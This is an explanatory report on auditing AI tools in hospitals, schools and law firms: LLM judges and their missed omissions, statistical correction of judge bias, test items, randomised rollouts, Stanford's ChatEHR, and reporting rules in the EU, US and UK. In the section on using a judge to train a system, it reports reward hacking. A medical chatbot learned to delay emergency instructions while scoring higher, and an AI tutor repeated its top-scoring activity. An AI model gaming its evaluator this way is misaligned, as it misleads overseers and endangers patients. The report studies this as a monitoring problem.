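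Three reviewers per decision are enough to settle disagreements by a workable rule. Chen, Jiang and colleagues usually used the middle of the three scores in their audit, but a senior physician decided when the harm scores differed by two or more levels on a four-level scale. Senior physicians also checked a random 10% of the other decisions, in case all three reviewers had made the same mistake.

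### Using an LLM judge to extend the review

Unlike clinicians, an LLM judge can read every note, and some judges do well on narrow tasks. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports on one that assessed answers to patients' questions around surgery at the Mayo Clinic. The judge agreed with physicians on 93.1% of 1,285 exchanges, with a kappa of 0.85.

A judge can also agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss every unsafe one. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine 100 notes, of which five are unsafe because they omit an emergency instruction. A judge that passes every note agrees with clinicians on 95 of them but misses all five unsafe ones. Another judge that catches all five but wrongly flags five safe notes also agrees on 95. Their kappas differ, at 0 and 0.64, but the simplest check is to count how many unsafe notes each judge missed.

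The perspective describes a study by Gershon and colleagues of a paediatric tool, in which LLM judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when the judges had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

A German hospital's audit also shows why agreement with experts is a poor way to choose a judge. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, which caught between 13% and 90% of the clinical errors in letters to cancer patients, depending on the model and prompt. The judge that caught 90% agreed least with the experts, probably because it raised more false alarms. In a separate exercise, replacing the experts with a judge changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two texts.

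Omissions remain the hardest errors for judges to detect. Fox and colleagues gave their eight judge designs an intact note and an altered copy. The judges scored the copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or changed fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would score 50%. Checking the note fact by fact worked better, but the more sensitive version flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the intact ones.

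The judges that *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested on chatbot answers to patients were too weak to decide which cases clinicians should read. Clinicians relying on them would have had to review over 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, which would have saved almost no work.

Training an AI judge on local examples can help it agree with practitioners. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. On one set of difficult diagnostic cases, its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92%. The model runs on a single graphics processor, so a hospital can keep its patients' data on site. But a judge trained to imitate a panel of physicians will also learn their mistakes.

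### Correcting the judge's error rate

Even a biased judge can help to estimate an error rate if clinicians label a random subset of the notes. **Prediction-powered inference**, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's average bias on that subset and subtracts it from the judge's results for the other notes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula:

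θ̂ = (1/n) Σ Ŷᵢ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here Ŷ is 1 if the judge reports a serious error and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is the clinician's verdict, coded the same way. The first sum covers the *n* notes that only the judge has read, and the second covers the *m* notes that both have read.

Suppose clinicians read a random 200 of 10,000 notes and find serious errors in 16 (8%). The judge flags 24 of the same 200 (12%), so it overstates the rate by four percentage points. It flags 980 of the other 9,800 notes (10%). The corrected estimate is 10% − 4% = 6%. This is lower than the clinicians' 8% because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the other notes, which suggests that the sample happened to include more bad notes than usual.

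The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and clinicians disagree on individual notes. If they disagree on ten of the 200, the margin of error is about 3.1 points either side, compared with 3.8 for the clinicians' verdicts alone. The clinicians would have to read about 290 notes to match that margin without the judge. If the judge flagged a random half of the notes, the margin would grow to about eight points. PPI++, a refined version of the method, avoids this by giving a poor judge less weight.

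The subset has to be random. Notes that users complained about would give a misleading estimate of the judge's bias, and so might notes from a single department. Most versions of the method also require a sampling plan fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), so reviewers shouldn't choose the next notes based on what they just found.

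Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer an older correction based on how often the judge is right about good outputs and how often it is right about bad ones. The correction still works if the labelled subset has a different share of bad outputs from the rest, as long as those two rates are the same in both sets. One of their examples needed about 200 labelled cases to get an interval less than ten points wide. Chen, Lu and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is more precise when the subset is random, so a hospital that controls its own sampling should usually choose that method.

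Both methods correct the overall rate, but neither shows which individual notes the judge got wrong. The hospital also has to repeat the labelling when the judge changes, including when a vendor updates the underlying model.

### When the judge helps to choose or train the system

A team may use a judge's scores to decide which version of a scribe to release, or to train the scribe, so the judge's mistakes can affect the product. For example, the judge may not detect when a note omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A version that often omits this advice can then score as well as one that includes it, or higher if its notes are better in other ways. The omission could become more common while the scores rise.

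Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which this kind of training made a medical chatbot's answers less appropriate by physicians' criteria that were not used in the training. The judge added up points for separate items, so the chatbot could delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one judge, but by only 13.1 when scored by a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

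The perspective argues that a judge used to guide a change should not be the only source of evidence that the change worked. Clinicians should compare the old and new versions on cases not used in development, without knowing which version is which or how the judge scored them. The team should also decide beforehand what result would justify a release.

These requirements are untested proposals, and some of the evidence comes from preprints, but the basic argument is sound. The AI tutor that learned to repeat its highest-scoring activity is another example of the same problem. Current practice often omits even a basic check. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, 13 had no human expert validate the judge.

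### Turning findings into test items

Every error that reviewers find can become a test item. For an AI scribe, the item would be the recording, with the patient's identity removed, and a list of facts that the note must contain. The hospital or vendor can then run each new version of the scribe on the same recordings to see whether old errors have returned.

The answer key needs as much care as the recordings. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, so they built their key from the transcripts instead. Creating flawed notes was also difficult. Only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed their checks. The others often failed because the same fact was still somewhere else in the note.

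Some items should stay hidden from the people improving the system. If the hospital in the first example turned its 44 bad notes into test items, it could give the vendor 30 and keep 14. It should split them by consultation, as Fox and colleagues did, because two items from the same consultation share most of their content. Once results on the hidden items start to guide revisions, those items are no longer an independent test, and the hospital needs new ones from its regular sampling.

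NZQA's marking software shows why a fixed hidden set is useful. The software's exact agreement with human markers rose from 72.7% in late 2025 to 79.6% in 2026, after NZQA retrained it. But the questions, the students and the way NZQA selected the answers had also changed, so Dong and Darr could not attribute the improvement to the retraining alone. Running both versions on the same unseen answers would have shown how much difference the retraining made.

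Such items come mainly from cases that went wrong before, so a score on them is not an error rate, and it can't reveal new faults. Chen, Jiang and colleagues gave AI systems a detailed correction after their first error, which fixed the error 73.6% of the time. But in 30.2% of cases, a new, unrelated unsafe decision followed within the next two steps, compared with 19.7% after a simple instruction to reconsider. A hospital that retested only the original fault would have missed these new errors, so hospitals should also review a fresh random sample after each major change.

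### When to randomise

Reviewers can find errors in a scribe's notes, but a comparison group is needed to show whether the scribe saves time or helps patients. If a wrong conclusion about the tool could affect many patients and would be hard to reverse, the hospital should assign the tool at random and measure outcomes. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers preferred the work of clinicians with AI Consult, but the effect on treatment failure was uncertain, so reviews alone would have given too favourable an impression.

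A hospital can randomise a rollout without denying anyone the tool for long. If it can train only a few departments each month, it can draw lots for the order, then compare the departments that have the tool with those still waiting. It should still review a planned sample of notes. The randomised trial of the Nabla and DAX scribes measured errors by surveying doctors instead of auditing notes, as Fox and colleagues point out, so it left the error rate unknown.

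The main obstacle is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 4% to 3%, a trial needs about 5,300 patients in each group. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, which raises the number by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

where *k* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 50 patients each and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so each group needs about 10,500 patients and 210 clinicians.

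A hospital does not need a trial to act on an obvious fault. If a random sample shows that an AI scribe records the wrong drug dose in 4% of notes, the hospital should fix or withdraw the scribe. A small, reversible change, such as new wording in a prompt, may need only a blinded comparison and some monitoring afterwards.

### What each method costs

The table assumes that one reviewer needs ten minutes to check a note and half an hour to write a test item. Checking a fifth of the 300 notes a second time would add ten hours.

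| Method | Example | Practitioners' time | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading flagged cases only | 100 notes | 17 hours | Finding faults to fix |
| Planned sample | 300 notes | 50 hours | Estimating the error rate |
| LLM judge with a random labelled subset | 200 notes | 33 hours, plus setting up the judge | Estimating the error rate from fewer readings |
| Test items | 100 items | 50 hours, then little for each rerun | Checking updates for known faults |
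| Randomised rollout | 420 clinicians, 21,000 patients | Months of coordination | Measuring the effect on outcomes |

A small school that uses software to mark essays could pick 60 at random and have a teacher mark them without seeing the software's scores. At five minutes each, that takes five hours. If six of the teacher's marks differ from the software's by a whole grade, the rate is 10%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 20%. That is precise enough to show whether such differences are common. Having a second teacher mark the same essays, as in the comparison suggested for Texas, would take another five hours.

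The school couldn't learn much from its own trial of an AI tutor. A trial with 30 pupils in each group would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly twice the average benefit of tutoring in the meta-analyses. The school would do better to rely on larger trials elsewhere.

A small law firm could check one random citation from each of 100 AI answers. At six minutes each, this would take ten hours. Even if all 100 were sound, up to 3% of the tool's citations could still be bad, so the firm would still have to check every citation before filing. Instead of sampling separately, it could record the result of each of those checks. This would take almost no extra time and let the firm calculate an error rate. The record wouldn't include relevant cases the tool had failed to find, so a lawyer should also research a few randomly chosen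 questions without the tool.

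## Who has to collect practitioners' reports and act on them?

Sampling notes and reading complaints takes staff time, and in most places no law requires anyone to do either. As of December 2026, the strongest duties apply to makers of regulated medical devices, a category that excludes many AI scribes and nearly all AI tools for teachers and lawyers.

### What each collector can see

Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision at the visit was to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

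The scribe's developer may have the recording, the draft and the doctor's correction. It could search other customers' notes to see whether the scribe often writes the opposite when a doctor decides to stop a drug. The hospital can find out whether the error stayed in the record and whether the patient kept taking the drug. A regulator learns of the case only if somebody reports it, but it can combine reports from many hospitals and may be able to compel the developer to act.

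| Collector | Can see | Usually can't see | Reason not to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Drafts, edits and version changes across customers | What happened to the patient, pupil or client | Evidence of faults can cost sales and support lawsuits |
| Institution | Local records, the staff involved and the number of uses | The same fault elsewhere, or unannounced updates | It chose the tool, and a known fault creates work and liability |
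| Outside body | Reports from many places | Unreported faults and, often, the number of uses | Each investigation uses up a limited budget |

The institution is best placed to collect reports first, because practitioners already work there and it can check what they say against its own records. But it may not want to hear about problems. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* describes a scribe that a Canadian health system deployed itself. The paper gives figures for use and cost, but the health system had not formally evaluated the quality of the notes. Doctors rated documentation quality lowest in a survey, though few responded.

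### Stanford's ChatEHR

Stanford's health system both develops and uses ChatEHR, so it can see most of what a developer or a user would see. ChatEHR loads a patient's record into a language model so staff can ask questions about the patient without leaving the record system. It also runs seven "automations", which apply a fixed prompt to many patients, for example to find those who might need hospice care. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

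*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford tested ChatEHR. The team used MedHELM, a collection of 37 medical benchmarks, to help choose language models. To choose among three versions of ChatEHR's standing instructions, a physician scored 50 answers from each.

In early pilots, about two-thirds of the automated summaries written for ear, nose and throat doctors before a patient's visit were usable, but only one in eight of the shift summaries written for nurses were. A single score for summarisation could have hidden this difference.

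The pilot of the chat tool ChatEHR began in January 2025 with 15 users and grew to about 150. The team ran two surveys, interviewed 15 clinicians and administrative staff, and answered questions in an online channel. In response to users' feedback, the team added live data and records from other health systems, and let users choose which dates and types of record to search. More than half of later sessions used outside records. In one case, a pathologist had failed to identify a cancer after almost 70 stains of a lymph node sample. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from elsewhere, which led to a definite answer.

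Before the full release, the team used an LLM to check summaries against patients' records. It counted a statement as a hallucination if the record didn't support it and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it. Stanford's executives saw the pilot's results in August 2025 and approved a release to about 7,000 clinicians, who first had to watch a video with instructions to verify the answers. The team then repeated the check on a tenth of the conversations from the first 12 weeks.

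| | Pilot (July 2025) | After release (September to December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one such error | 44% | 50% |

If the later sample was typical, ChatEHR made about 16,500 such errors in those 12 weeks. Many of the errors in the pilot concerned the order of events, numerical values or who had done something. The true number could be lower. The LLM checked statements only against passages that a search had retrieved, so it may have marked correct statements as hallucinations when the search missed the evidence. But the check didn't count omissions.

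Users' ratings would have given a more favorable impression. Few users rated answers, but those who did gave a thumbs-up to 72.6% of the patient history summaries.

*Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine*, the team's article in *Nature Medicine*, concludes that benchmarks are not enough to monitor how clinicians use such a system, mainly because nobody can list in advance what clinicians will ask. Shah and colleagues used software to sort clinicians' queries and found 849 kinds of medical task. Only ten of the 20 most common matched a task in MedHELM, although clinicians had helped validate the benchmark's list of 121 tasks.

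This conclusion applies to open-ended chat. Stanford still relies on benchmarks for its automations, where the task is fixed. Each automation has its own set of cases labelled by clinicians, which the team reruns whenever the underlying model changes. Clinicians also record whether they agree with the automation's output, and their verdicts become new test cases. They agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they judged, and 20% of the patients they confirmed were later referred to inpatient hospice care.

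Even this programme lacks some important measurements. Shah and colleagues credit one automation, which identifies patients who could move to a unit for less serious cases, with at least $2.4 million a year in extra revenue. But they have no figure for its accuracy in use, because it started before Stanford consistently collected clinicians' verdicts. They also estimate that the chat tool saves $2.2 million a year in staff time, but they assumed that each query saves ten minutes rather than measuring it. The studies of AI scribes show that such estimates can differ widely from the time savings recorded in logs.

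Most hospitals would struggle to copy the programme. The language models behind the chat tool cost only about $1,500 a month, but Stanford also has data scientists, software engineers and academic researchers in its IT department. A smaller hospital would probably have to buy a tool and require the vendor to report usage counts and every update.

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains detailed duties to monitor "high-risk" AI. These systems include some medical devices, software that marks pupils' work, and tools that help judges interpret the law. Three articles matter most here:

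- Article 72 requires the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or ten if someone has died.
- Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a school or court, to monitor the system, tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents, and suspend use if the system appears to pose a risk.

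None of this binds anyone in practice yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and justice, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment postpones the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets deployers' duties. Incident reporting is in a later chapter, but a provider can't have a duty to report on high-risk systems before the law classifies any. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for incident reporting on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

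Some products will stay exempt for longer. A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and if one unit was sold before then, the same exemption covers every other unit of that product model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An essay-marking tool that private schools bought in 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules indefinitely. How long such products stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying language model as a significant change, since vendors replace these often.

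The amendment also drops a planned compulsory template for providers' monitoring plans. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council say this lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. But authorities will find it harder to compare products if each provider defines and counts errors differently.

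Incident reporting will miss most of what practitioners notice. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early among its aims, but the AI Act limits "serious incident" to events such as death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights. Software that marks 2% of essays a grade too low would probably not qualify, even if hundreds of teachers complained. Providers must collect performance data from deployers or other sources, but the Act doesn't require them to ask teachers or doctors what they think.

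The EU's AI Office will supervise most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive those developers' incident reports directly, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This change could make patterns easier to spot, because a fault that appeared once in each of ten countries would be reported to one office instead of ten.

### Medical devices in the US and UK

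In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already requires reports about medical devices, including those that use AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, normally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. They don't have to report a malfunction that harmed nobody. For example, a hospital doesn't have to report that software missed a cancer if a radiologist caught it. Doctors' private offices are exempt from all these requirements.

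These rules depend on someone recognising an individual event. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in actual use, including how to detect a gradual decline, but the request created no new duties.

The same month, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance that covers more kinds of tool. It advises hospitals to monitor AI after they introduce it and to report safety events confidentially, for example to a patient safety organisation, which collects such reports from many hospitals. The guidance would cover the tacrolimus error, but it is voluntary.

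Stricter rules that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025 require device manufacturers to actively monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Clinicians and patients can also report problems directly through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which accepts reports about software. The scheme is the closest of these official channels to a national system for practitioners' reports, but reporting is voluntary.

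Many AI scribes fall outside the US rules for medical devices, because the law excludes some administrative and record-keeping software and vendors generally sell scribes as documentation tools. The tacrolimus error would then not have to be reported to the FDA, even though a wrong instruction in a note can harm a patient as surely as a faulty device can. In England, the same product may carry reporting duties, because NHS England says in its 2025 guidance that scribes which use generative AI to summarise a consultation are likely to count as medical devices.

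### Do official databases catch AI faults?

The FDA's database of device reports, MAUDE, has existed for decades, so researchers can check how well it works for AI. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. For instance, a report that a scan "was wrong" is little use without the image, the software version and what the software displayed.

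Lyell and colleagues found in *More than algorithms* (2023) that 82% of 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices came from problems with the data fed into the device, such as poor images. Only 7% involved the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm. The 7% figure may be too low, because manufacturers send most of the reports in MAUDE, and they are less likely than a nurse or doctor to know that someone misunderstood the screen or trusted a wrong answer.

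*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), by Babic and colleagues, examined reports on about 950 AI devices in the FDA's MAUDE database and found that nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. The other devices might be safe, little used or under-reported, but MAUDE can't show which because it doesn't record how often devices are used. Babic and colleagues also argue that the system suits sudden breakdowns better than faults typical of AI. For example, if a model's accuracy slips from 90% to 80% as a hospital's patients change, no single error looks like a malfunction.

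These studies suggest that extending device reporting to scribes would help less than it might seem. Regulators would also need the software version, the AI's output and the number of uses, and vendors could supply all three automatically.

### Schools and courts

Schools have product standards but few channels for teachers' reports. England's Department for Education first published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025. It expects suppliers to meet standards on matters such as filtering, privacy and testing, and to have a formal complaints process. A teacher's complaint therefore goes to the product's supplier, and other schools may never hear of it. Texas districts can ask for a pupil's answer to be rescored, but that process exists to correct the pupil's mark.

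In law, the rules on AI deal almost entirely with the lawyers who use it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains lawyers' duties to understand AI tools, protect clients' information and check the output. Some US judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have verified their citations. In June 2025, the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could be referred to their regulator or face contempt proceedings. None of these measures collects lawyers' reports of faults in particular products.

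Charlotin's database partly fills the gap by recording cases in which invented material reached a court. But a lawyer who catches a false citation before filing, as the rules require, leaves no public record of it, so careful checking reduces what the public learns about which tools make mistakes.

A bar association could collect lawyers' reports cheaply with a form that asks for the product, the date, the false citation and what was wrong with it, but no client details. Lawyers would be more willing to use the form if the association promised not to treat a report as evidence of misconduct. Other lawyers could learn from the reports what to check for. Vendors that think the reports make their tools look worse than they are could publish how many questions the tools answer.
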